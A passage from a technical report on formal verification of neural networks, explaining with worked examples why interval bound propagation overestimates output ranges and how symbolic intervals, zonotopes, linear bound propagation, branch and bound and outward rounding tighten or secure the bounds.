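| 4,000 | 0.101 |

It takes 400 parts to get within 10% of the true maximum. In the last part, x lies in [0.995, 1], so 2.1x lies in [2.0895, 2.1] and 2x in [1.99, 2], and the difference is at most 2.1 − 1.99 = 0.11. The computed interval here is still 41 times as wide as the exact range. Splitting does not change that ratio and improves the bound only by making both widths smaller. Each further decimal digit of accuracy requires ten times as many parts.

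A proof may need less accuracy than that. In the classifier example on [1, 3], the lower bound on the margin with n parts is 0.1 − 4/n, which is positive from 41 parts onwards. A computer can check 41 parts quickly, but this example has only one input. With d inputs, each in [−1, 1], the same comparison is between 2.1(x₁ + ... + x_d) and 2(x₁ + ... + x_d). The true maximum of the difference is 0.1d and the computed upper bound is d(0.1 + 4/n), so each input again needs 400 parts to bring the bound within 10% of the true maximum. That makes 400ᵈ boxes, which is 160,000 for two inputs and 64 million for three.

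Splitting every input equally can also waste effort, because some inputs cause no overestimation. Paulsen and colleagues illustrate this with

ReLU(5x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂)

for x₁ in [1, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [5, 15] + [0, 2] − [0, 1] = [4, 17], and the exact range is [5, 16]. Splitting x₁ in the middle gives [4, 12] and [9, 17], whose union is [4, 17] again. More parts wouldn't help, because x₁ occurs only once and so contributes nothing to the dependency problem. Dividing x₂ into ten parts instead gives [4.8, 16.2]. In a formula this short, one can see which input to split. For networks, Paulsen and colleagues note that finding the best order is difficult and that the best known methods are all heuristics.

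### The same pair with a ReLU

In a network, the values 2.1x and 2x would usually pass through a ReLU before anything else happens to them. For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(2.1x) lies in [0, 2.1] and ReLU(2x) in [0, 2], and interval subtraction gives

[0, 2.1] − [0, 2] = [−2, 2.1].

If x is negative, both ReLUs output 0 and so does their difference. If x is positive, the difference is 0.1x as before. The exact range is therefore [0, 0.1]. No input can produce the computed lower bound of −2, because the first ReLU outputs 0 only when x is at most 0, and the second outputs 2 only when x is 1.

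The computed interval is now 4.1 wide and the exact range is 0.1 wide, so the ratio is 41, the same as without the ReLU. The ratio is unchanged because ReLU(ax) = a·ReLU(x) for any positive constant a. The two outputs are therefore 2.1y and 2y, where y = ReLU(x) lies in [0, 1], and the general formula applies to y.

The ReLU does more harm to the more sophisticated methods. Without it, the mean-value form from the previous section gives the exact answer, because the slope of the difference is 2.1 − 2 = 0.1 everywhere and the bound around x = 0 is therefore 0.1 · [−1, 1] = [−0.1, 0.1]. With the ReLUs, the slope of the first function can be anything in [0, 2.1] and that of the second anything in [0, 2]. Subtracting these intervals gives [−2, 2.1] for the slope of the difference, and multiplying by [−1, 1] gives a bound of [−2.1, 2.1], slightly worse than plain subtraction. The dependency problem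 now affects the slopes instead of the values. Paulsen and colleagues make a similar point about symbolic intervals, which keep x in the bounds as a variable. These are exact for 2.1x − 2x, but give only [−2, 2.1] when both ReLUs are unstable, as they are here.

Splitting at x = 0 makes both ReLUs stable. On [−1, 0] both output 0, so the difference is exactly 0. On [0, 1] both leave their inputs unchanged, but plain interval arithmetic still computes [0, 2.1] − [0, 2] = [−2, 2.1], so the union of the two halves is no better than the original bound. The right half needs 200 parts to bring the upper bound down to 0.11. If the bounds on each half are written as functions of x, the single split at 0 gives the exact range [0, 0.1].

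## Passing intervals through affine layers and ReLUs, up to 2018

Interval bound propagation (IBP) starts from a box of inputs and computes an interval for each neuron in the first layer. Those intervals form the input box for the second layer, and so on up to the output. The inclusion theorem guarantees that the final intervals are sound. The method needs only two rules, one for affine layers and one for activation functions.

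### The two rules

One output of an affine layer is z = w₁x₁ + ... + wₙxₙ + b, where each input xⱼ lies in [lⱼ, uⱼ]. The term wⱼxⱼ is smallest at lⱼ and largest at uⱼ if wⱼ is positive, and the reverse if wⱼ is negative. The lower bound of z is the sum of the terms' smallest values plus b, and the upper bound is the sum of their largest values plus b.

Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, write this rule for a whole layer by splitting the weight matrix in two. W⁺ contains the positive entries of W and zeros elsewhere, and W⁻ contains the negative entries and zeros elsewhere. If l and u are the vectors of lower and upper bounds on the inputs, the bounds on the outputs are

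- lower: W⁺l + W⁻u + b
- upper: W⁺u + W⁻l + b

The same rule has a shorter form in terms of centres and radii. Let μ = (l + u)/2 be the centre of the box and r = (u − l)/2 its radius in each coordinate, so that l = μ − r and u = μ + r. Substituting these into the lower bound gives

W⁺(μ − r) + W⁻(μ + r) + b = (W⁺ + W⁻)μ + b − (W⁺ − W⁻)r.

Here W⁺ + W⁻ is simply W, and W⁺ − W⁻ is |W|, the matrix of the absolute values of the weights. The lower bound is therefore Wμ + b − |W|r, and the same steps give Wμ + b + |W|r for the upper bound. In other words:

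- new centre: Wμ + b
- new radius: |W|r

The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary input. The radii add up without cancelling because |W| has no negative entries.

For a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both endpoints, so [−1, 1] becomes [0, 1]. This works because ReLU is non-decreasing. If l ≤ z ≤ u, then ReLU(l) ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ ReLU(u), and ReLU(z) equals these bounds at z = l and z = u. The same argument holds for any non-decreasing activation, including sigmoid and tanh. It fails for a function such as |z|, which is 1 at both ends of [−1, 1] but 0 at z = 0.

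An ordinary forward pass multiplies one vector by W in each layer. IBP multiplies μ by W and r by |W|, so it takes about twice as many multiplications. Szász and Bánhelyi (2024), in *Effective inclusion methods for verification of ReLU neural networks*, timed interval evaluation on a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons. It took 0.058 seconds on a CPU and less than 0.001 seconds on a GPU.

### How intervals reached network verification

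Researchers passed ranges through neural networks long before they wanted to prove robustness. People criticised neural networks for being hard to understand, and in 1994 Sebastian Thrun, then at the University of Bonn, used validity interval analysis to extract if-then rules from trained networks. He tested the method on a robot arm.

Reluplex, the exact solver from 2017 described earlier, treats each neuron's value as a variable with a lower and an upper bound. When it splits a ReLU into cases, it can use the new limit on that ReLU's input to tighten the bounds on other neurons. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) explains that such deductions can rule out further case splits. Katz and colleagues list deriving bounds this way among the details that were crucial to the solver's speed.

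In 2018, intervals became a verification method in their own right. Timon Gehr and colleagues built AI2, which applied abstract interpretation to neural networks. Patrick and Radhia Cousot had introduced abstract interpretation in 1977 to analyse computer programs. It replaces the set of values a program can produce with a simpler set that contains it, and a box is one of the simplest choices. Matthew Mirman, Gehr and Martin Vechev then used such bounds to train networks in a system called DiffAI. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, trained larger networks with plain intervals, but acknowledged that the resulting bound "can be quite weak for general networks".

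Tighter methods still use IBP as a component. Le and colleagues describe it as the fastest and loosest of the main bounding methods, and their verifier first uses IBP to compute an interval for every layer.

### One affine layer is exact

The weakness of IBP doesn't come from any single layer. If the inputs of an affine layer can take every value in a box, the rule gives the exact range of each output. An output reaches its computed upper bound when each input xⱼ equals uⱼ if its weight is positive and lⱼ otherwise. This is a corner of the box, so it is a permitted input. The opposite corner gives the lower bound. The output is continuous, so it also takes every value in between.

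Applying a ReLU to an exact range gives another exact range, so the intervals for the first hidden layer are exact, as Csendes also points out. But different outputs may reach their maxima at different corners of the input box, as x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ do for inputs in [0, 1]². Their intervals are [0, 2] and [−1, 1], but the possible pairs of outputs form a diamond with corners (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1, −1). The diamond has area 2 and the box has area 4, so half of the box that IBP passes to the next layer consists of combinations that no input can produce.

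### A network with two hidden neurons

Suppose the next layer subtracts one neuron from the other:

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

This is the small network from the start of the report with the plus sign between its neurons changed to a minus. The input box has centre (½, ½) and radius (½, ½), and IBP proceeds as follows.

| Step | Centre | Radius | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (½, ½) | (½, ½) | [0, 1], [0, 1] |
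| Hidden layer, before ReLU | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | [0, 2], [−1, 1] |
| Hidden layer, after ReLU | (1, ½) | (1, ½) | [0, 2], [0, 1] |
| Output | ½ | 1½ | [−1, 2] |

The exact range is [0, 2]. If x₁ is at least x₂, both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged and the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂. Otherwise the second neuron outputs 0 and the output is x₁ + x₂. Both expressions lie between 0 and 2, and the output is 0 at (0, 0) and 2 at (1, 1).

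The computed lower bound of −1 would require the first neuron to output 0 and the second to output 1. The first outputs 0 only at the input (0, 0), where the second also outputs 0. After the ReLUs, the possible pairs of neuron values fill the triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (1, 1), which excludes the point (0, 1) that IBP uses to compute its lower bound.

A negative weight is a subtraction, so the dependency problem can arise inside any ordinary network. It doesn't matter much which layer contains the negative weight. The original network, which adds the two neurons, has only positive weights in its output layer and a negative weight in its hidden layer, and IBP still gives [0, 3] instead of [0, 2]. If a network has no negative weights, IBP is exact, because every neuron reaches its maximum at the upper corner of the input box and its minimum at the lower corner.

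Interval arithmetic can lose accuracy even in a network with a single hidden layer, although Csendes suggests that such networks avoid the problem and cites a theorem that they can represent essentially any function. The theorem relies on an output neuron that combines the hidden neurons with positive and negative weights, and interval arithmetic loses accuracy when it computes this combination. Csendes's own example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [0, 1], has one hidden layer, and interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1] for a function that is always 0.

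This loss of accuracy can make a proof fail. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a small classifier with two inputs in [−1, 1]. The second class's score minus the first's is at most −0.3, so the classifier always picks the first class. IBP gives an upper bound of 0.6 on this difference, which is too loose to prove that.

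### When layers can be merged

We can write 2.1x − 2x as a two-layer network with weights 2.1 and 2 in the first layer and 1 and −1 in the second. For x in [−1, 1], IBP gives the same bounds as interval subtraction, [−4.1, 4.1] without ReLUs and [−2, 2.1] with ReLUs between the layers.

The input x reaches the output along two paths, and the products of the weights on these paths are 2.1 · 1 = 2.1 and 2 · (−1) = −2. The exact radius is the absolute value of their sum, 0.1. IBP adds their absolute values instead and gets 4.1. Mao and colleagues prove the general version for networks without ReLUs. For two layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, the radii are

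- exact: |W₂W₁|r
- IBP: |W₂||W₁|r

They agree for every input box only if, for each input and each output, no two paths between them have products of opposite sign.

Multiplying the matrices before computing any intervals therefore removes the loss. A verifier can do this for any two affine steps with no ReLU between them. One common case is the margin between two class scores, because the layer that computes the scores is usually affine and so is the subtraction. If the scores are 2.1y and 2y for a hidden value y in [−1, 1], merging the steps leaves a single weight of 0.1 and gives the exact margin [−0.1, 0.1]. Merging doesn't help with ReLU(2.1x) − ReLU(2x), because the ReLUs come between the two affine steps.

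Across the input box, a stable ReLU either always passes its input on unchanged or always outputs 0. If every ReLU were stable, a verifier could merge the whole network into one affine layer, but this is rarely possible unless the box is tiny. In a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, Csendes found at least one unstable ReLU for 9,178 images of handwritten digits when the input intervals had width 0.1, and for 310 images when they had width 0.001. According to Mao and colleagues, only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and boxes that researchers typically study.

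### The wrapping effect

IBP can lose accuracy at an exponential rate even in a network with no ReLUs. Let H be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), the same one as in the hidden layer above, and start from the box [−1, 1]². One application of H gives x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, each with radius 2, which is exact. Applying H again gives

(x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ and (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂.

Two applications therefore multiply every input by 2, and the exact radius is 2. IBP doubles the radius each time, giving 4.

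| Layers | Exact radius | IBP radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 32 | 1,024 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 |

The ratio doubles with every two layers. H turns the square by 45 degrees, flips it and enlarges it into a diamond. IBP draws an upright square around the diamond, with twice its area, and passes that square to the next layer, which turns it again. Mathematicians who compute guaranteed bounds for moving systems, such as the orbit of a planet, call this the wrapping effect, because each step wraps the true set in a new box. Like the dependency problem, it happens because a box doesn't record that its coordinates were computed from the same inputs.

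Krukowski and colleagues analysed the effect for random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a set without changing its size and are a natural choice for initialising deep networks. With n neurons per layer, each layer multiplies the IBP radius by about √(2n/π), which is about 8 for n = 100. After four layers the IBP radius is about 4,000 times the original, while the exact radius is only about 8 times, because the four matrices multiply to a single orthogonal matrix. Mao and colleagues found a similar pattern for untrained networks without ReLUs, where the ratio of the exact radius to the IBP radius falls polynomially with the width of the layers and exponentially with their number.

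Krukowski and colleagues also tested trained networks, which have ReLUs and whose weights aren't random. They trained image classifiers, drew boxes of various sizes around points near the boundary between two classes, and compared the output widths from IBP with those from affine arithmetic. They also evaluated each network at 1,000 random points in each box. The smallest box around those outputs can't be wider than the smallest box around all possible outputs, so its width is a lower bound on the true width.

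The outputs were probabilities, so a bound of width 1 gives no information. IBP reached this width even for moderately small boxes, while affine arithmetic still gave useful bounds for large ones. On the medium and large networks, affine arithmetic came close to the widths from random sampling, so most of IBP's extra width was overestimation. The gap was smaller for networks trained with IBP. The test was hard because many of the points were blends of two images and all of them lay where a classifier is least certain.

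Szász and Bánhelyi compare the output widths of six image classifiers under plain intervals and under bounds that express each neuron as a formula in the inputs. The table gives the average widths for their smaller input intervals (ε = 0.02).

| Layers × neurons | Training | Plain intervals | Formulas in the inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 50 | ordinary | 4.70 | 0.62 |
| 3 × 100 | ordinary | 9.62 | 0.56 |
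| 4 × 1,024 | ordinary | 1,088.51 | 1.20 |
| 6 × 500 | ordinary | 35.15 | 0.08 |
| 6 × 500 | against attacks of size 0.1 | 96.23 | 0.02 |
| 6 × 500 | against attacks of size 0.3 | 29.60 | 0.01 |

The bounds in the last column are also sound, so the exact ranges can't be wider than those bounds. Plain intervals were therefore at least 900 times too wide on the network with 1,024 neurons per layer. The formulas took about 1.6 times as long to compute on a CPU and about five times as long on a GPU.

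### Rounding and deployed networks

These formulas assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds its floating-point numbers. The bounds stay sound if the program rounds them outwards, as Sunaga did in 1958. With three decimal digits, for example, 1.01 · 1.01 = 1.0201 becomes the interval [1.02, 1.03]. Csendes notes that outward rounding usually has a negligible effect on the width.

Tsao and Talbot write in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026) that many verifiers nevertheless leave out this outward rounding. The verifier PyRAT rounds outwards on CPUs but not on GPUs, where it relies on a library that offers no control over rounding.

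Outward rounding guarantees that the interval contains the exact result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that a deployed network doesn't compute the exact result, and that its output may lie outside the interval. The order of addition is enough to cause this. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 has one binary digit too many, and the computer normally rounds it to 2⁵³. Adding from left to right gives

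- 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1
- 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0

A verifier that adds in the first order never rounds, so its interval is [1, 1]. This contains the exact sum but not 0, which a deployed network outputs if it adds in the second order. If the verifier also used the second order, it would enclose 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, the nearest numbers the format can represent. Its final interval would then be [0, 2], which contains both 0 and the exact sum.

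Szász and colleagues prove that IBP bounds the deployed network's output if the verifier uses the same number format and the same fixed order of operations as the network. The order is often unknown, because parallel hardware can change it between runs. If any order is possible, some sums can fall outside the computed interval, and tighter methods have the same problem. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest possible result, and they suspect that finding the order that does is NP-hard.

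In most networks these differences affect only the last few digits, so they are unlikely to invalidate a proof with a comfortable margin. The example above depends on two huge numbers that cancel, which would be unusual in an ordinary network, but someone could insert them deliberately to deceive a verifier. When Szász and colleagues did this, every verifier they tested wrongly approved some of the networks.

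Tsao and Talbot's verifier, JET, rounds outwards on both ordinary processors and GPUs. It passes intervals forwards and backwards through the network, and splits the input box when the bounds are too wide. On nine small benchmark problems, with a limit of five minutes each, JET gave no wrong answers but solved only two and ran out of time on the other seven. The leading verifier αβ-CROWN and the GPU version of PyRAT each declared at least one faulty network safe when their built-in counterexample searches were switched off. Two other verifiers made no such mistakes and solved more problems than JET. JET's intervals enclose the results of exact arithmetic, so they don't by themselves cover a deployed network that adds in a different order.

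*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) defines the network inside Lean, a programming language whose proofs a computer can check. It uses the same definition to run the network and to bound it, which avoids errors in converting the network from one program to another. It models 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit and proves that its interval operations enclose the exact results. It explicitly assumes how GPUs behave instead of proving it. One stage of training a small controller took about 1,212 seconds with the modelled arithmetic, compared with 0.015 seconds in ordinary Python.

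George and colleagues also tested the bounds on 30 robustness problems for a network that classifies handwritten digits. IBP proved none of them, and a tighter method that bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs proved six. To save time, they ran these tests with Lean's built-in floating-point numbers, which the soundness proofs don't cover.

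## Keeping track of the shared input, 2018 to 2026

A plain interval records a neuron's lower and upper bounds but not how the neuron depends on the network's inputs. Three methods published in 2018 keep this information: symbolic intervals, zonotopes for neural networks and linear bound propagation. All three are exact as long as a network only adds, subtracts and multiplies by constants. They simplify 2.1x − 2x to 0.1x, and they avoid the wrapping effect described in the previous section. At an unstable ReLU, however, all three must approximate.

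### Symbolic intervals

The verifier ReluVal (2018) writes the lower and upper bound of each neuron as linear expressions in the inputs. Paulsen and colleagues apply this to their pair of functions. The symbolic interval of 2.1x is [2.1x, 2.1x] and that of 2x is [2x, 2x]. The ordinary subtraction rule then gives

[2.1x − 2x, 2.1x − 2x] = [0.1x, 0.1x].

The verifier replaces x with its range only at this point, which gives the exact answer, [−0.1, 0.1]. This replacement, called concretisation, is harmless at the end of a calculation, but in the middle it discards the dependence on x that later steps need.

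ReluVal carries both expressions through a stable ReLU exactly, but it can't do so for an unstable one. For x in [−1, 1], ReLU(2.1x) has a kink at x = 0, so no single linear expression equals it, and ReluVal concretises it to [0, 2.1]. It also concretises ReLU(2x), to [0, 2], and the difference is

[0, 2.1] − [0, 2] = [−2, 2.1].

This is the plain interval result again.

Symbolic intervals do better when most ReLUs are stable, which is common in practice. For stable neurons, they have the same effect as merging layers, without rewriting the network. But a single unstable neuron can feed every neuron in the next layer, and all of those then carry its concretised interval.

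### Zonotopes

A zonotope represents each neuron as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise terms in [−1, 1], as affine arithmetic does. The 2018 verifier AI2 could use zonotopes as well as boxes, and DeepZ introduced a tighter rule for ReLUs later that year.

Suppose the input z of an unstable ReLU lies in [l, u]. The line from (l, 0) to (u, u) has slope λ = u/(u − l), and ReLU(z) never rises above it. ReLU(z) also never falls below λz, the parallel line through the origin. The vertical distance between the two lines is −λl, so half of it is μ = −λl/2, and

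ReLU(z) = λz + μ + μ·ε,

where ε is a new noise term in [−1, 1]. Athavale and colleagues explain that a stable ReLU needs no new term, because a zonotope represents it exactly.

For 2.1x, l is −2.1 and u is 2.1, so λ is ½ and μ is 0.525. For 2x, λ is again ½ and μ is 0.5. The input x is itself a noise term because it ranges over [−1, 1]. The rule gives

- ReLU(2.1x) = 1.05x + 0.525 + 0.525ε₁
- ReLU(2x) = x + 0.5 + 0.5ε₂
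- difference = 0.05x + 0.025 + 0.525ε₁ − 0.5ε₂

The difference deviates from the centre, 0.025, by at most 0.05 + 0.525 + 0.5 = 1.075, so it lies in [−1.05, 1.1]. This interval is about half as wide as the plain interval result but still 21.5 times as wide as the exact range, [0, 0.1].

Almost all of the remaining width comes from ε₁ and ε₂. The terms in x nearly cancel, but the noise terms don't, because they are treated as independent. Here they are both equal to 2|x| − 1 at every x, since ReLU(2.1x) = 1.05x + 1.05|x| and ReLU(2x) = x + |x|. With one shared noise term ε, the difference would be 0.05x + 0.025 + 0.025ε, which lies in [−0.05, 0.1]. The rule can't use a shared term because it approximates one ReLU at a time, and the errors of two ReLUs usually differ. So the dependency problem now affects the neurons' approximation errors instead of their values. Differential zonotopes, covered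 later in this report, address this by bounding the difference itself.

Zonotopes can give looser bounds than plain intervals for a single neuron. The expression for ReLU(2.1x) above ranges over [−1.05, 2.1], although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. A verifier can avoid this loss by computing both ranges and keeping the larger lower bound and the smaller upper bound.

For the small network f at the start of the report, the rule gives [0, 2.5]. Plain intervals give [0, 3], and the exact range is [0, 2]. Athavale and colleagues report a sound but unnecessarily wide bound of [0, 3] for their zonotope because they give the new noise term a coefficient of 0.5, while the rule requires only 0.25.

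### Linear bound propagation

CROWN (2018) and DeepPoly (2019) bound each unstable ReLU between two lines that need not be parallel. The upper line is the one from (l, 0) to (u, u) again:

ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l), with λ = u/(u − l).

The lower line can be αz for any α between 0 and 1. It never rises above the ReLU, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

To bound an output, the verifier works backwards from it, replacing each neuron with one of its two lines, then replacing the neurons in that line, until only the inputs remain. Le and colleagues call this back-substitution. For an upper bound on the output, the verifier uses the upper line for a neuron with a positive coefficient and the lower line for one with a negative coefficient.

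For ReLU(2.1x) − ReLU(2x), the upper lines are 1.05x + 1.05 and x + 1. The lower lines are 2.1αx and 2βx, where α and β are slopes we may choose separately. Substituting them gives

- upper bound: 1.05x + 1.05 − 2βx = 1.05 + (1.05 − 2β)x
- lower bound: 2.1αx − x − 1 = −1 + (2.1α − 1)x

Over [−1, 1], these are at most 1.05 + |1.05 − 2β| and at least −1 − |2.1α − 1|. The best choices, β = 0.525 and α ≈ 0.476, remove x and give [−1, 1.05].

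The result depends heavily on the slopes of the lower lines. DeepPoly uses 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lower and upper lines. Here the areas are equal. Choosing 0 for both ReLUs gives [−2, 2.1], no better than plain intervals, and choosing 1 for both gives [−2.1, 2]. Setting both slopes to ½ makes the lower lines parallel to the upper ones and gives the zonotope's answer, [−1.05, 1.1].

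α-CROWN, the method of *Fast and Complete* (2020), treats the slopes as adjustable numbers and improves them by gradient descent. Every choice between 0 and 1 is sound, so the search can stop at any time and still return a valid bound. But no choice of slopes can improve on [−1, 1.05] for this pair. At x = 0, both lower lines pass through 0, while the upper lines are at 1.05 and 1. The bounds therefore allow a difference of 1.05 or −1 at an input where both ReLUs output 0.

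The table gives the bounds for the four small functions used so far. The inputs of the second and third functions lie in [0, 1], and the fourth has x₁ in [1, 3] and x₂ in [−1, 1].

| Function | Plain intervals | Zonotopes | Linear bounds, best slopes | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(2.1x) − ReLU(2x) | [−2, 2.1] | [−1.05, 1.1] | [−1, 1.05] | [0, 0.1] |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | [0, 3] | [0, 2.5] | [0, 2.5] | [0, 2] |
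| ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | [−1, 2] | [−0.5, 2] | [−0.5, 2] | [0, 2] |
| ReLU(5x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂) | [4, 17] | [4, 16.5] | [4.5, 16] | [5, 16] |

A linear programming solver can use both lower lines, 0 and z, at once, but for ReLU(2.1x) − ReLU(2x) it still gives [−1, 1.05], for the same reason as before. *Fast and Complete* claims that α-CROWN can find tighter bounds than such solvers on larger networks. This is because a solver usually starts from fixed intervals for the hidden neurons, while α-CROWN can improve those intervals too. Approximating one neuron at a time still limits how tight the bounds can be. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* (Tang, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which even the exact solution of such a relaxation left much of the gap open, and points to methods that approximate several neurons jointly.

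### When the inputs depend on each other

None of these methods can recover a relation that the input box leaves out. Le and colleagues encountered this problem in 2026 in a network that reconstructs images from radio signals. Imperfect channel estimation leaves every received symbol rotated by the same unknown angle. The usual encoding gives each of the 2k coordinates of k symbols its own interval, as though each symbol could be rotated by a different angle.

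Le and colleagues instead made the rotation the input. A rotation has two coordinates, its cosine and sine, and each received coordinate is a linear function of them. They put this function in front of the network as an extra affine layer, so the verifier tracked two inputs that all the symbols shared. For their largest model, the median bound on the average pixel error fell from 0.46 to 0.27. For angles of up to 10 degrees, their method certified 192 cases, compared with 19 for a similarly trained network with the usual encoding.

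### Branch and bound

As shown earlier, splitting [−1, 1] at x = 0 makes both ReLUs in ReLU(2.1x) − ReLU(2x) stable but does not tighten the plain interval bounds. All three methods, however, give the exact range, [0, 0.1], after the split, because none of them has to approximate a stable ReLU.

The split has to be in the right place. If we split at 0.5, both ReLUs are still unstable on [−1, 0.5], and the best linear bounds for the whole region are about [−0.67, 0.7].

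Branch and bound automates this process. The verifier first bounds the output over the whole region. If the bound proves the property, it stops. Otherwise it searches for a counterexample, and if it finds none, it splits the region and repeats these steps on each part. It can split the region by dividing the range of an input, or by fixing a ReLU as on in one part and off in the other.

With several inputs, the verifier must decide which one to split. Paulsen and colleagues' example,

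ReLU(5x₁) + ReLU(2x₂) − ReLU(x₂),

shows how much this matters. Symbolic intervals give [4, 17] at first, because both ReLUs of x₂ are unstable, and splitting x₁ helps them no more than it helped plain intervals. Splitting x₂ at 0 gives 5x₁ on the negative half and 5x₁ + x₂ on the positive half. These expressions lie in [5, 15] and [5, 16], so one split gives the exact range.

ReluVal's rule would split x₁ first. It splits the input with the most influence on the output, measured as the width of the input's interval times an upper bound on the slope. This is 2 · 5 = 10 for x₁ and 2 · 2 = 4 for x₂. After one split, the value for x₁ is 5, which is still more than 4, so the rule splits x₁ again. This lowers the value to 2.5, so the rule then splits x₂ and finishes with eight boxes instead of two. The rule fails here because x₁ has a large influence on the output but causes no overestimation.

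For some properties, no sequence of input splits is enough. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, use a network that computes the larger of two inputs in [0, 1]:

max(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x)

Its exact range is [0, 1]. Plain intervals give [0, 2], and symbolic bounds that use lines for unstable ReLUs give [0, 1.5]. If we halve both input intervals n times, the box in the upper right corner still contains part of the diagonal y = x, where the second ReLU has its kink. The upper bound there is 1 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, which approaches 1 but never reaches it. A verifier could prove this way that the output stays below 1.001, but not that it never exceeds 1.

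Hjort and Rezine therefore cut the square along y = x. The network outputs y on one side and x on the other, so two parts are enough to prove the limit of 1. Their tool, DCut, changes the coordinates of the input so that one axis runs perpendicular to the cut. It then repeats the analysis in the original coordinates with the neuron's state fixed, because the new coordinates alone still give [0, 1.5] in this example.

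DCut needed up to two orders of magnitude fewer splits than ReluVal on the collision-avoidance networks from the Reluplex experiments. Each cut requires solving linear programs, but these involve only the inputs and the cuts made so far. The comparison included only one competitor, ReluVal, which dates from 2018.

### Using what a split reveals

Cutting a ReLU's input range at zero is the same as splitting on that neuron. Neuron splitting suits networks with many inputs, because halving the range of every pixel in an image would produce far too many boxes. In principle, it also always finishes, because the network is affine once a verifier has fixed every ReLU as on or off.

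However, a verifier can fail to use much of the information from such a split. Suppose it splits on ReLU(2.1x) and considers the case 2.1x ≥ 0. Then x ≥ 0, so ReLU(2x) is also on. But if the verifier keeps its original interval for 2x, [−2, 2], it still treats ReLU(2x) as unstable. Even if it uses x ≥ 0 to bound the output, the two cases together only bound the output to [−1, 0.1], and it has to split again on ReLU(2x).

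*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing verifiers kept their original intervals for hidden neurons because recomputing them after every split took too long. The paper's first remedy, relaxed clipping, uses the split condition to shrink the input box. If the condition is 2.1x ≥ 0, the box [−1, 1] becomes [0, 1]. The verifier then evaluates its stored expression 2x on the new box and gets [0, 2], so ReLU(2x) is stable and the bound for this case is exact.

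With more inputs, the result is again only a box. Suppose a split adds the condition x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.5 on the unit square. Since x₂ is at least 0, x₁ is at most 0.5, and by symmetry so is x₂. The box shrinks to [0, 0.5]², where x₁ + x₂ can still reach 1 even though the condition limits it to 0.5. As in plain interval arithmetic, the box loses the relation between the inputs.

Complete clipping keeps the condition and bounds each neuron over the points of the box that satisfy it. With a single condition, finding each bound is a small linear program, which Zhou and colleagues solve exactly by adjusting one multiplier and sorting the inputs by a ratio of coefficients. With several conditions, they adjust one multiplier at a time. Their method took 0.0028 seconds per round on a GPU, while a commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds and had similar accuracy.

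In one example with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, recomputing all the hidden bounds could take 10 seconds per subproblem, while evaluating the stored expressions on a smaller box took 0.3 seconds. On its best benchmark, Clip-and-Verify reduced the number of subproblems by 96%.

### Costs, and the remaining uses of plain intervals

A plain interval stores two numbers per neuron. For a 28 × 28 image, a symbolic interval stores two expressions per neuron, each with 784 coefficients and a constant, or 1,570 numbers in total. A zonotope stores a centre, 784 coefficients for the pixels and one more for every unstable ReLU reached so far.

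Linear bound propagation takes more computation than interval arithmetic. It needs an interval for each ReLU's input before it can draw the lines that bound that ReLU, and a separate back-substitution from that layer gives the tightest interval. A network with ten layers therefore takes 1 + 2 + ... + 10 = 55 layer steps instead of ten. Each step also multiplies whole matrices of coefficients, while interval arithmetic multiplies only vectors. α-CROWN repeats this work each time it adjusts the slopes.

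Measured times can grow much less than these counts suggest, because computers multiply large matrices efficiently. In Szász and Bánhelyi's timings above, computing with formulas in the inputs took at most about five times as long as computing with plain intervals. The tighter bounds can also save time overall by reducing the number of splits, as with ReLU(2.1x) − ReLU(2x).

Plain intervals remain useful as a first step, as in Le and colleagues' version of α-CROWN. They identify which ReLUs may be unstable and supply the endpoints l and u for the lines that bound them. Loose intervals make this step less accurate because they make more ReLUs appear unstable and raise the upper lines. Tang notes that a verifier can also intersect the interval and linear bounds at each layer.

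### The leading verifiers in 2025 and 2026

Since 2020, researchers have compared verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for each property it proves or refutes within the time limit, and loses 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers scale the results so that the best tool on each benchmark receives 100.

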